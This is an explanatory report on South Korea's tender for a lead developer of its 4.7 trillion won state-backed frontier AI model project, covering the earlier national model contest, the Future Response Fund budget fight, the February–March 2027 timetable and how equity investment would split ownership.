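# South Korea's tender for the lead developer of its 4.7 trillion won frontier AI project

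## What is being tendered, and why it is separate from the earlier contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT plans to choose one developer for its frontier AI project, which aims to build a model that ranks among the most capable in the world. The state intends to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into the project in 2027, and private investors are to add a corresponding amount. The ministry wants to pick the developer by open competition as early as February 2027 and start work in March, as Lee reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, presented the project to reporters in Seoul on 2 October 2026, and press reports appeared on 5 October. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December.

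Single firms, consortia and companies set up for the purpose may all apply, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The winner becomes the lead developer, which officials also call the "anchor company" because they expect other firms to gather around it.

The state is providing its money as an equity investment rather than a grant, so it will receive shares in return. Officials want the public to share in any profit, as Nam reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The money is to come from the Future Response Fund, a state fund created with the 2027 budget. Private investors must put in money corresponding to the state's, a condition called "matching". Before the state can invest, the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to examine the finances, which Ryu expects to take considerable time. The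 investment may go through a special purpose company set up only to carry out this project, but the ministry had not decided on this in October.

### What a frontier model takes, and why a state might want one

A model that leads the field this winter may be ordinary by next autumn, so the standard for a "frontier" model keeps changing. *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026), published in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the US edition of a Korean business daily, describes such models as going beyond fluent talk to plan, write code and carry out complicated work without a person stepping in.

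To train an AI model, a developer feeds a huge amount of text and other material through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and keeps correcting the numbers until the network's output is good. This takes data, GPUs and people who know how to run the training. GPUs are chips, first made for graphics, that do many calculations at once. Developers measure the data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

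The science ministry's budget proposal of 1 September allots 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, and 25 billion won for a programme to develop researchers, according to inews24 (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The first two items come to 4.65 trillion won, which is probably why some Korean outlets print 4.6 trillion and others 4.7. Chips account for more than four-fifths of that. Because the researcher programme is so small, the lead developer would presumably have to pay its researchers largely from private money.

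The government wants a Korean model partly to secure access, even though Korean firms can already rent American models and download Chinese ones. The business daily Edaily reported that the US government had temporarily blocked access in Korea to Mythos 5, a top model from the American company Anthropic, and that people in and around the ministry took the episode as a lesson in the risk of depending on others. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, makes a broader case. *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026), published by inews24 on 30 September, reports a Facebook post in which Bae called frontier AI a national strategic asset and predicted a widening gap between countries that have it and countries that do not. Bae also conceded that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use.

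The tender also reflects a national ambition. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the 2026 to 2028 action plan of the government's AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), set the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and listed securing AI models among twelve strategic areas. South Korea already ranks third by number of notable models, with eight in 2025, behind the United States and China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Bae cited. But that count is a poor guide to the gap between South Korea's best model and the world's leading ones, and the ministry is now worried about that gap.

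The access argument is limited because nobody in Beijing or Washington can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that already sits on a Korean server. Ryu's stated aim is a model roughly as good as the best of those, so if the project succeeds, Korean firms will get few abilities that they could not have downloaded. The country would gain control over later versions, over what goes into the training, and over a model it can trust with sensitive work.

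### The national model contest

South Korea was already paying for homegrown models when this plan appeared. In June 2025 the government launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans shorten to "Dokpamo". A foundation model is a general model on which others build specific products. This national contest aimed to use purely domestic technology to produce large language models that could compete abroad, as reported in The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

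For the earlier contest, the ministry chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and offered them GPUs, data and help with talent. It planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Only three teams passed the first stage. The ministry added a fourth, the start-up Motif Technologies, through a supplementary call, but eliminated it in August 2026. The three remaining teams are led by LG AI Research, the LG group's laboratory; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; and Upstage, a start-up.

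The third stage began in September 2026 and runs to the end of January 2027. In mid-February the ministry is to select two finalists, which it will support until the end of 2027. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, ZDNet Korea, 2026) gives these dates and the contest's exact target, which is at least 95% of the performance of leading global models released in the previous six months. The six-month window makes the target hard because each new release from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google raises the level a team must reach.

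Each team receives about 1,000 GPUs. Bae has attributed this scale to the state's shortage of GPUs when officials designed the contest. Elimination was therefore a way to ration GPUs as well as to find the best team, since each team that left freed processors for the rest. Ryu told reporters that the contest "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated", and that the ministry had seen the risk but thought it unavoidable. 헤럴드경제 미주판 reported that the government had spent more than 200 billion won on the contest through the second evaluation. The state's share of the frontier AI project alone would be about twenty times that.

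### The case Ryu made on 2 October

Ryu traced the new project to April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry then began to ask whether the contest should continue as planned, and consulted companies and experts until mid-June. In ZDNet Korea's 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, Ryu said the companies and experts agreed that competition had moved to another level after Mythos and that a programme of the contest's size could not respond to it. Bae had also said publicly by July that support on the contest's scale was unlikely to produce a model of Mythos's class.

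Ryu said the ministry had asked firms and experts whether putting more money into the existing contest would close the gap, with the state still dividing resources among rivals but giving each of them more GPUs. In inews24's 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, he said they agreed that South Korea could keep up only by concentrating its resources, and that handing out GPUs a thousand at a time would not be enough.

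This makes sense because a large training run uses thousands of linked GPUs as one machine, and GPUs in a rival's data centre contribute nothing to it. Three teams with 1,000 GPUs each train three models sized for 1,000 GPUs, however large the national total. Even the planned 10,000, split three ways, would leave each team with about 3,300.

But concentrating the money on one lead developer removes a protection that the earlier contest provided. If one of three teams makes a bad technical choice, the other two can continue, and the ministry can compare their results before it commits more money. With a single developer, the ministry has to make the right choice before the work begins. The consultation is also weaker evidence than Ryu suggested, because those consulted included participants in the earlier contest. They may well bid for the new money, which gives them a strong reason to say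 that the frontier requires a far larger programme.

Ryu concluded from this that policy should follow two tracks. One is to develop a frontier model, and the other is to spread the models the contest has already produced through industry, in versions suited to particular fields. Ryu rejected the suggestion that the new project would absorb the contest, preferring to speak of the contest's "evolution" or "spread".

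Bae told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that the ministry had originally considered entrusting the frontier model to the contest's two finalists, as inews24's 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* reported. But a firm that had competed for about 1,000 GPUs would then have received 10,000 or more without facing any new competitor, and officials foresaw accusations of favouritism. Largely for that reason, they opened a separate call and changed the support from a grant to equity.

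The change seems to have come late, at least in public. The ministry was still studying ways to link the two programmes when it presented its budget proposal on 1 September, and a week later Financial News (2026) reported that the question remained open.

### The quarrel over two programmes

By the end of September, Korean newspapers were reporting that the ministry was reconsidering the whole contest, including whether to hold its last round. Critics said the government was undermining its own competition while three teams were still working to win it. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, criticised the official explanation that the world had changed. In a post quoted by Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, Han wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing when the contest began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy."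 The point is partly fair, because a contest that updates its target every six months assumes that rivals will improve. But its designers may not have foreseen how quickly they would do so, and Ryu's defence rests on that speed.

The briefing on 2 October was meant to calm matters but at first made them worse. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) quotes Ryu as saying of the contest's finalists, "We will select two. That is certain." But Ryu also described the two tracks as an enlargement of the contest, and told reporters that the ministry was still considering whether to support the finalists in 2027 as it had promised. That night the ministry clarified that the frontier AI project was a separate, new programme that neither ended nor replaced the contest. The contest would still produce two finalists in February, followed by the planned fourth round of support. The ministry acknowledged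 that its attempt to explain how the two were connected had caused confusion.

The ministry has said in writing that the contest will continue, but its finalists do not enter the frontier AI project automatically. In October Ryu was still considering whether to give them some advantage in the tender, while holding that consideration for two firms must not distort the use of the whole budget. The schedule also makes things harder for them, because the ministry planned to open the tender in December and finish judging the contest in February. An expert who had served on the contest's jury told 이 that companies were bound to be confused when a new programme opened before the old one had been judged.

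Academics have asked whether the country needs both the frontier project and the earlier contest. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, and doubts that the contest is worth continuing just to honour a policy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the contest also aimed to build what was then considered a frontier model. Choi wants the government to define its new goal and timetable first, and warns against paying twice for the same datasets.

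Bae replies that the two kinds of model serve different needs. A factory or a hospital may do better with a smaller model that is cheap, fast, secure and trained for its field, while the frontier model is for cybersecurity threats and problems that earlier systems could not solve. This is plausible on cost alone, since few firms need the largest model for routine work. But it is hard to reconcile with the earlier contest's formal goal, which is still 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, because a team pursuing that target is building the kind of general model the new project is supposed to supply. Bae appears to see the problem, as the minister's post of 30 September argued that the contest should now go beyond benchmark scores and produce AI that workplaces choose to use. Whether the third stage will reward that depends on its criteria, which the ministry was still discussing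 with the three teams in October.

Lawmakers have also asked who made the decision. At the audit on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party demanded the records of the meetings where officials had decided to invest such a sum. Bae answered that he had made the proposal himself, that discussions with the presidential office and the budget authorities had followed, and that some of the minutes were not yet in order, according to inews24's 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

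## From the budget vote to the March 2027 launch

As of 6 December 2026, the frontier AI project has funding but, judging by press reports up to 3 December, no open tender. There are nine steps between the government's budget bill and the start of work, and three are complete. The other six have to fit into less than four months, and several have no published date.

| Step | Who acts | Date | State on 6 December 2026 |
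|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill | Cabinet | 1 September 2026 | Approved |
| Parliamentary audit | Parliament's science committee | 6 and 23 October 2026 | Over; the draft budget remains unpublished |
| Budget vote | Parliament | 2 December 2026 | Passed |
| Public notice | Science ministry | Planned for December 2026 | No sign of it by 3 December |
| Bids | Companies and consortia | No date | Waiting for the notice |
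| Evaluation | Science ministry | No date | Waiting for bids |
| Financial review | Korea Development Bank | No date | Waiting for a candidate |
| Selection | Science ministry | February 2027 at the earliest | Pending |
| Launch | Lead developer | March 2027 | Pending |

### The budget bill and the demand for records

The cabinet approved the 2027 budget bill on 1 September. In *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*, 강 (2026) reported 5.6 trillion won for top-level AI models and technology. The project's GPUs, training data and researcher programme make up 4.675 trillion won of that. On 8 September, Edaily reported in *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) that the 4.7 trillion won would come from the Future Response Fund as equity.

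Each autumn, before parliament votes on the budget, its committees question ministers in hearings known as the parliamentary audit. At the 6 October hearing, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha demanded records of how officials had reached their decision. Bae Kyung-hoon said the plan was still at the stage of collecting ideas. When Park asked again, Bae replied that handing over the records would require consultation with other ministries and the presidential office, according to inews24.

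On 23 October, Park complained again that the ministry had not produced even the internal document proposing the project, and that it was withholding the draft budget it had reportedly sent to the budget authorities on 29 May. Bae answered that officials had minuted only some meetings, and that the ministry had submitted everything it had formally recorded. The budget authorities objected to releasing the draft because parliament had never received such a document. Bae would not override them, but offered to let Park's office come and read the draft. The minister also denied that the president had ordered the project, as 서 reported.

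The offer lets one lawmaker's office check the draft, but the public still cannot. The draft dates from 29 May, and by Ryu Je-myung's account the ministry went on consulting companies and experts until mid-June. Either the ministry asked for a sum on this scale before it had finished consulting on whether the project made sense, or the May draft described something else, perhaps the earlier plan to give the work to the finalists of the national model contest. The draft would show which explanation is right, but Bae's own history of the project fits the second better.

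None of this delayed the funding. A dispute over the fund that was to provide the money was a larger threat to the timetable.

### The Future Response Fund

A boom in semiconductors has lifted South Korea's tax revenue far above its long-term trend. The government decided to put the excess into a new fund to smooth yearly swings in revenue and to pay for long-term investment. Park Hong-keun, the budget minister, defended the idea at an audit on 8 October, arguing that the government should invest the windfall in young people, new sources of growth, the regions, and education and talent rather than spend it all in a single year, as 손 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 박홍근 “반도체 호황 재원, 청년·성장동력에 투자”*, reported.

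The fund has five accounts. A general account collects and manages the money, and the other four spend it, one for each of the minister's purposes. The frontier AI project belongs to the growth account, which pays for AI development, strategic technologies and research. Ordinary support programmes mostly give grants and subsidies, but the growth account can also lend money and buy shares, as 이 explained in October. This makes the equity investment possible.

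In the government's original plan, the fund held 162.3 trillion won: 45.4 trillion for projects in 2027, 12.5 trillion to reduce new government borrowing, and 104.4 trillion to keep in reserve (이, 2026, *821조 예산 심사 본격화…'162조 미래대응기금' 놓고 여야 격돌*, inews24).

Lawmakers had concerns about the fund before they had seen the budget bill. At a budget committee session on 24 August, members of the opposition People Power Party said it could become pocket money for the government, spent without parliamentary review. Members of the ruling Democratic Party supported its purpose but also wanted parliament to keep full control, as 박 (2026) reported in the Electronic Times article *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”*. They worried most about a rule that let the government change the fund's main spending items by up to 30% without a vote, or as much as 13.6 trillion won of the 45.4 trillion won in projects.

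By mid-November the People Power Party wanted to abolish the fund and restore 30.5 trillion won of tax transfers to local governments. Its members explained why on 26 November, when the budget subcommittee took up the fund, six days before the legal deadline for the budget. Na Kyung-won argued that the state should use a windfall to pay its debts and put the rest through the ordinary budget. Song Eon-seog objected to making public finances depend on a single industry, and cited the National Assembly Budget Office, which expects no excess revenue from 2029. Lee Jong-wook called the fund a device for letting the government spend as it pleased, according to the Electronic Times.

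The warning about 2029 matters less for the first payment to the lead developer, which a windfall expected in 2027 will fund, than for later funding. A developer has to keep training new models to stay near the frontier, and the 4.7 trillion won covers the state's contribution for one year. If the lead developer needs more capital in 2029, it may have to ask a fund that is no longer growing.

Na's point about debt is harder to answer, because repaying a bond saves a known amount of interest, whereas shares in an AI developer might end up worth a great deal or nothing. The government's case depends on benefits that would not appear on a balance sheet, such as secure access to a capable model.

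### The compromise of 2 December

The floor leaders of the two main parties, Han Byung-do for the Democrats and Jeong Jeom-sig for the People Power Party, negotiated through 1 December without success but reached a deal the next day. The opposition accepted the fund, and in return the government gave up some of its freedom to run it. The share of spending that the government can alter without parliament fell from 30% to 20%, and the fund gained a legal basis for using spare money to repay state bonds, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026). Parliament passed the budget that night by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (조, 2026).

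The parties also cut the fund's project spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to about 39 trillion, mostly by moving eleven projects worth 6.9 trillion won to the general budget or to other funds. These projects included child allowances, marriage and birth grants and rental housing for young people. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, Financial News, 2026) gives the final split. The growth account has 13.7 trillion won, and the frontier AI project will take about a third of it.

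The fund as a whole grew to 201.5 trillion won, mainly because the government is adding excess tax revenue from 2026. About 129 trillion won of that will be held in reserve.

The new 20% limit still gives the government considerable discretion because it applies to each main spending item, and many of these run to trillions of won. If the frontier AI project counts as its own item, the government could raise or cut its funding by about 940 billion won without asking parliament, compared with about 1.4 trillion under the original rule. The project's funding could therefore change enough to matter to a bidder even after parliament has approved it.

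### Did the 4.7 trillion won survive?

The final budget almost certainly includes the equity investment, although no published account lists it separately. The ministry's summary gives 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to start developing a top-level Korean model, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. That is 100 billion won less than the October figure of 4.7 trillion, which could suggest a cut.

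But Park Jeong-ha was already using the lower figure, 4.6 trillion won, at the audit of 6 October, before parliament had changed anything. It also covers the same three items, which came to 4.675 trillion in the September bill. If the ministry rounded its new figure in the usual way, parliament cut at most about 125 billion won, or less than 3%.

The wider budget totals also suggest that the project's funding was not cut. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, and its overall budget rose by 81.5 billion won during parliament's review. The fund shrank, but the reduction did not affect the project. The eleven projects transferred out of the fund were worth slightly more than the whole reduction, so the projects that stayed gained about half a trillion won in total.

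The negotiations left little written record that could confirm this. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that committee review of the fund bill had in effect stopped, that disputed items had gone to a smaller group that keeps no transcript, and that the two big parties had settled the rest in private. The detailed budget tables should eventually show the equity line, but until then the comparison of totals is the best evidence available.

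### The outline that did not appear

Ryu said on 2 October that the ministry aimed to publish the tender notice as soon as parliament approved the budget. Nam reported from the same briefing that an outline of the application criteria would come first, before the end of October. The outline does not seem to have appeared. In *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, a 14 October column in the business outlet Newsway, 유 (2026) observed that companies still could not see how the ministry would choose among them or what support they would get. On 23 October Bae told parliament that the ministry was still discussing whether to invest through a special purpose company or in some other way.

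The promise may never have been realistic. Choi Dong-won, the ministry's director for AI infrastructure policy, told reporters at the same briefing that officials could not announce a programme's contents before parliament settled its budget. 이, who also reported on the briefing, expected the details to take about three months, which would be around the turn of the year.

That obstacle disappeared on 2 December, but the notice did not follow immediately. The next day, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reported reactions to the AI budget from companies and academics. The article describes the money for a top-level model but doesn't mention a tender or criteria. The notice is not yet late, since the ministry can still keep its word by publishing it at any time in December.

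If the notice is late, the most likely cause is that the ministry has not finished designing the investment. In October officials had not decided on the legal form, the selection criteria or whether to allow foreign money. Bidders need to know all of these before they can choose partners. The ministry could publish on time and leave these questions for later guidance, but that would shift the delay onto the bidders. The contents of the notice will therefore be as useful a measure of progress as its date. If it lacks a form of investment, a scoring table or a deadline, the tender will have opened only formally.

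### Counting back from February

The ministry has published no schedule showing how much time bidders and the bank would have, but another AI tender it ran in the summer of 2026 gives a rough measure of its speed. That programme, "AI for All", will offer the whole population a free chatbot. The ministry briefed bidders on 21 July and closed the call three weeks later, on 11 August, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Six bidders applied, according to 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*. On 28 August, 17 days after the call closed, the ministry chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT.

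If the frontier tender moves at the same pace, the time left for the Korea Development Bank depends on when the notice comes out. The latest date for a February selection is Friday 26 February 2027, the last working day of the month.

| Notice published | Bids close | Evaluation ends | Left for the bank before 26 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December | 28 December | 14 January | About 6 weeks |
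| 22 December | 12 January | 29 January | 4 weeks |
| 4 January | 25 January | 11 February | About 2 weeks |
| 19 January | 9 February | 26 February | None |

These estimates are generous. Under "AI for All", companies had to build a service on existing models and were offered a share of 512 GPUs. Bidders for the frontier project need a plan to build one of the world's better models with about 10,000 GPUs, and private investors willing to put in money on the scale of the state's. Three weeks is very little time for one board to approve a commitment of that size, let alone for several boards to agree on ownership. To give bidders six weeks and the bank four, the ministry would have had to publish the notice on 1 December, the day before parliament voted.

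Two things could ease this. The large companies have known about the project since at least early October, and the serious ones have presumably begun talking to partners, but they can do only so much before they know the terms. The bank could also start examining bids while the ministry's judges are still scoring them, but reviewing every bidder would take more work than reviewing only the winner.

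A shortage of bidders could also cause a delay. If nobody applied, or if only one consortium applied and the ministry wanted competition, it would probably have to advertise again. At the summer's pace, a second round would add more than five weeks. An extended deadline would be the first visible sign of trouble. A later sign could be the ministry taking longer to name the applicants than the week it took in the summer.

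### The bank's review

The Korea Development Bank is involved only because the state is buying shares, as 안 reported. The ministry switched from a grant to equity largely to avoid accusations of favouritism, but this added the bank's involvement, which is now the hardest step to fit into the schedule.

Neither the ministry nor the bank has published what the review will cover. It would presumably test whether the business plan is credible, whether the private money is firm and what the state's shares are worth. Those questions are difficult for any young AI company, because it must spend heavily on training while its income is small and uncertain. The bank could check an established company's accounts, but a special purpose company would have no history, so the bank would have to judge its plan and the strength of the companies behind it.

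Officials have also left open whether the review comes before or after the selection. If it comes before, a slow review would delay the selection until March or later. If it comes after, the ministry could still nominally meet its target by announcing a winner in February, while the investment waited for the bank. If the announcement named only a "preferred bidder", or a winner without an agreed sum, that would mean the financial work was still going on.

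### Two competitions in the same winter

The tender is supposed to open while the three remaining teams in the national model contest are still training their models for its third stage. Nam wrote in early October that the two finalists would be chosen by the end of 2026, but this cannot be right if the stage runs through January. 이 reported that the ministry's schedule puts the choice in mid-February, and the budget coverage of 1 September had already placed the evaluation in early 2027.

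The overlap leaves the ministry little time to meet its February target. Ryu said the ministry would consider the contest's results when choosing where to invest, so a selection "as early as February" would have to come in the second half of the month, after the results are known. If the finalists are named around 15 February, the ministry will have less than two weeks to weigh the results and announce a lead developer. The Lunar New Year holiday also removes two working days, 8 and 9 February, from the period just before the finalists are named.

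The order also creates practical problems for LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Each would have to write a bid for the larger project during the last weeks of the smaller one, probably with some of the same senior people. Each would also have to choose its partners without knowing whether it will be a finalist, a status that should help with investors whether or not the ministry gives it any formal weight. Nam reported that the finalists would be free to join the frontier project or to concentrate on models for particular industries. But if the selection is to happen in February, bids will have to close before the finalists are named. A finalist could therefore join the frontier project only if it had already bid, or if the winning consortium could add members later.

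The ministry also faces a risk if all three teams bid, because the strongest bid might come from the team that the contest eliminates in February. The ministry would then have to invest trillions of won in a company it had just eliminated or pass over the best proposal. Investing in the eliminated company would be defensible, since raising capital and running a very large training project take different skills from scoring well in a contest among smaller projects, but it would be hard to explain to the public.

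The ministry could solve most of this by keeping bidding open until after mid-February, so that the teams could bid with full knowledge of the contest's results and the judges could use those results properly. It would then miss the February selection and almost certainly the March start. A bid deadline after mid-February would therefore show that the ministry had chosen a cleaner process over its original timetable. A delay in the contest would have much the same effect, and the first sign of one would be an extension of the third stage beyond the end of January.

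### What would count as a launch in March

Ryu's "as early as February" was a best case, and the ministry could select a developer in April without breaking any formal commitment. The ministry faces political pressure not to wait that long, because the argument for the project rests on how fast foreign models are improving. There is no budgetary reason to hurry in the first weeks of the year, since the Future Response Fund starts in 2027 and the budget covers all of that year.

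Even a selection on 26 February would leave only about five weeks to the end of March. In that time, the state and the winner would have to sign an investment agreement, the private investors would have to provide their share of the money, and any special purpose company the ministry wants would have to be set up and registered. Researchers already employed by member companies could start preparing data and designing the model before this was finished. The ministry could then reasonably say that development had begun in March, even if the lead developer had not yet received any of the state's 4.7 trillion won. The date the fund pays for its shares will be a better measure of whether the project is on time.

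## The investment on offer: shares, matching money and ownership

The state will own part of the lead developer once the Future Response Fund invests. The teams in the national model contest receive processors and data, but their ownership does not change.

### What changes when the state buys shares

A company that receives a grant must spend it on the agreed purpose and account for it. Its owners keep all their shares, and if the work is profitable, the state collects only the usual taxes. If the company instead sells shares to the state, the state becomes a part-owner. It can then vote at shareholders' meetings, receive its portion of any dividend and later sell its shares for whatever they are then worth.

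Dividends are unlikely for years, because a developer near the frontier has to spend its income on the next model. The public's return would depend on selling the shares, probably after the developer went public. In October, officials gave no plan for a sale.

The size of the stake that 4.7 trillion won buys depends on the company's value before the investment, which is hard to judge when its main product does not exist yet.

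The state can also lose its money. If the developer fails, shareholders are paid only after lenders, suppliers and employees. There might not be much left for them, because the budget sets aside 3.85 trillion won of the state's money for GPUs, which lose value quickly. If the developer bought the chips itself and wrote them off evenly over five years, it would have to cover 770 billion won a year in depreciation before it could report a profit.

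Secure access to the model is one of the project's aims, but owning shares in the company does not automatically give the state the right to use it. The state would need a separate contract that guarantees access even if the company is sold.

### From two finalists to an open call

The ministry's first idea was to give the work to the contest's two finalists, but it dropped this for fear of seeming to favour them, Bae told parliament on 23 October. ZDNet Korea reported that officials had prepared the project in time for the May budget request, and that the ministry switched to an open call and equity investment after talks with the budget authorities.

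The project's size seems to have taken shape before its structure. By early July the press was reporting that the government would spend 5 trillion won of the semiconductor windfall and secure 10,000 GPUs. The ministry responded on 2 July that the government had settled nothing, but it also argued for concentrating resources, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026).

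The two changes deal with different complaints. An open call gives other firms a chance to compete, including the teams eliminated in the contest. Equity makes the winner's owners give up part of their ownership in return for public money. But one company or group will still receive nearly everything, and the state can still favour it by overpaying for its shares.

### One company, a consortium or a new company

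Press reports often treat a special purpose company as the plan, but the ministry has not chosen a form. According to 안, Ryu thought this was a natural reading of the choice of equity.

A consortium is an agreement among companies, so it normally has no shares to sell. This did not matter in the contest, because the state could give GPUs to a team's leader. To invest in a consortium, the state would have to buy shares in one of the members or in a new company that the members owned together. The table shows the likely effects of each form.

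| | Single company | Consortium | Special purpose company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Existing managers run the work, and the state votes as a shareholder | The lead company runs the work, within its contracts with partners | A new board answers to the state and the private investors |
| Speed | Work can start quickly, but agreeing a price may be slow | Partners first have to divide the tasks and costs | The company has to hire people and obtain technology |
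| Staff | Already in place | Stay with their present employers | Have to move or come on loan |
| Intellectual property | The company owns its old technology and the new model | Contracts divide it among the members | The new company owns the model but may need licences for older technology |
| Existing shareholders | Their stakes shrink | Stakes shrink only in a member that sells shares | They keep their stakes in the parent firms, which own part of the new company |

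A single company looks best placed to start in March 2027, since its researchers already work together and it owns the code they use. But the state would also be buying into everything else the company does. If it bought shares in a mobile operator, most of its money might in effect go into a telephone network, and the other shareholders would have to share the telephone profits with the state.

A special purpose company avoids that problem because it has no other business. It is also the easiest form to audit. Its weakness is staffing, because a researcher with a secure job and share options at a large firm may not want to join a company that exists for one project. Employers might also lend it only people they can spare. The shareholders would have to agree in advance what happens to the researchers and the model if the project ends.

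Nam said the possible new company would involve the country's top AI model developers. That would pool scarce researchers, but the firms have been competing in the contest for more than a year, and each would have to decide how much of its technology to reveal to the others. The finalists' researchers also could not work full time on both the new company's project and their contest models, which the state has promised to support until the end of 2027.

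The money might also pass through another fund. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026), a news agency story from 8 September, reported that the ministry planned to form an independent fund for the project. This may be a loose description of the Future Response Fund. If the ministry set up a separate fund, private investors could put their money into it instead of investing in the developer directly, and the fund's manager would probably vote on their behalf.

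### How much the state would own

The ministry has not published a ratio for the matching money, but Ryu's remarks suggest roughly equal amounts. 서 reported that Park Jeong-ha, at the hearing on 23 October, described a company with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money.

The figures below are illustrations that assume everyone pays cash, at the same price, for the same kind of share. An investor's stake is then the amount it invests divided by the company's value after all the new money is added. If the state invests 4.7 trillion won in a firm worth 2 trillion, and private investors together invest the same amount, the firm is worth 11.4 trillion afterwards and the state owns 4.7 divided by 11.4, or about 41%.

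| Illustration (trillion won) | Worth beforehand | State puts in | Private investors put in | State owns | New private investors own | Old owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company, equal matching | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 50% | – |
| New company, Park's figures | 0 | 5 | 11 | 31% | 69% | – |
| Smaller existing firm | 2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Larger existing firm | 20 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 16% | 16% | 68% |

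Under South Korean law, major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, need two-thirds of the votes cast. The state could block them alone with 41%, but with 31% it would need another shareholder's support if every shareholder voted, unless a separate agreement gave it a veto.

Another law lets the government designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least 50%, or at least 30% with effective control over its decisions. A new company with equal matching would reach the 50% threshold exactly. Designation would subject the company to government guidelines on pay and hiring, which would seriously handicap it in competing for AI researchers.

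This may explain why Park's private figure is more than twice the state's contribution. If the state puts in 4.7 trillion won, private investors have to add almost 11 trillion to bring the state's stake just below 30%. The total would be 15.7 trillion won, which rounds to Park's 16 trillion. This is only a guess, because nobody involved has publicly given it as the reason.

The price of an existing firm can matter as much as the ratio. Suppose the smaller firm is worth 2 trillion won, but the state and private investors value it at 4 trillion. The state would then get about 35% instead of 41%, and the shares it bought for 4.7 trillion won would initially be worth only about 4 trillion. The old owners would gain 1.4 trillion won, half of it from the state. An inflated valuation could therefore hide a very large favour to them, even after an open competition.

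A new company largely avoids this danger if every founder pays cash, but not if any founder contributes technology, because someone then has to decide what the technology is worth.

### Start-ups and large groups

In the equal-matching example, the owners of an existing firm would keep half of it only if it were already worth 9.4 trillion won. The founders and early investors of a start-up worth 2 trillion would become minority owners, with 18%. They might still accept, since 18% of a firm worth 11.4 trillion is worth as much as all of one worth 2 trillion, and the new money would let them attempt something they could not afford alone. But they would lose control, and two groups of new shareholders would each own more than twice as much as they did.

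Matching favours bidders who already have money. The start-up would also have to raise 4.7 trillion won privately, more than twice its own value. A large group could provide some or all of that itself and receive shares for it. If the owners of the firm worth 20 trillion won supplied the whole private contribution, they would keep 84% instead of 68%.

In a new company, a start-up could contribute technology and people while richer partners supplied the cash. If the partners valued its contribution at 1 trillion won, on top of the 4.7 trillion won that each of the two sides put in, the start-up would own a little under 10%. It might do most of the technical work but have very few votes. To protect its role, it would need a written right to appoint the technical leadership or veto certain decisions.

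Paying in stages would dilute the original owners less if the firm's value rose between payments. Suppose investors first put 2 trillion won into a start-up worth 2 trillion, and the resulting 4 trillion won firm doubled in value before they invested the remaining 7.4 trillion. The original owners would keep 26% instead of 18%. The state would also risk less at first and could stop if the early work went badly. But staged payments conflict with the main purpose of the money, since a large training run needs most of its GPUs at the same time.

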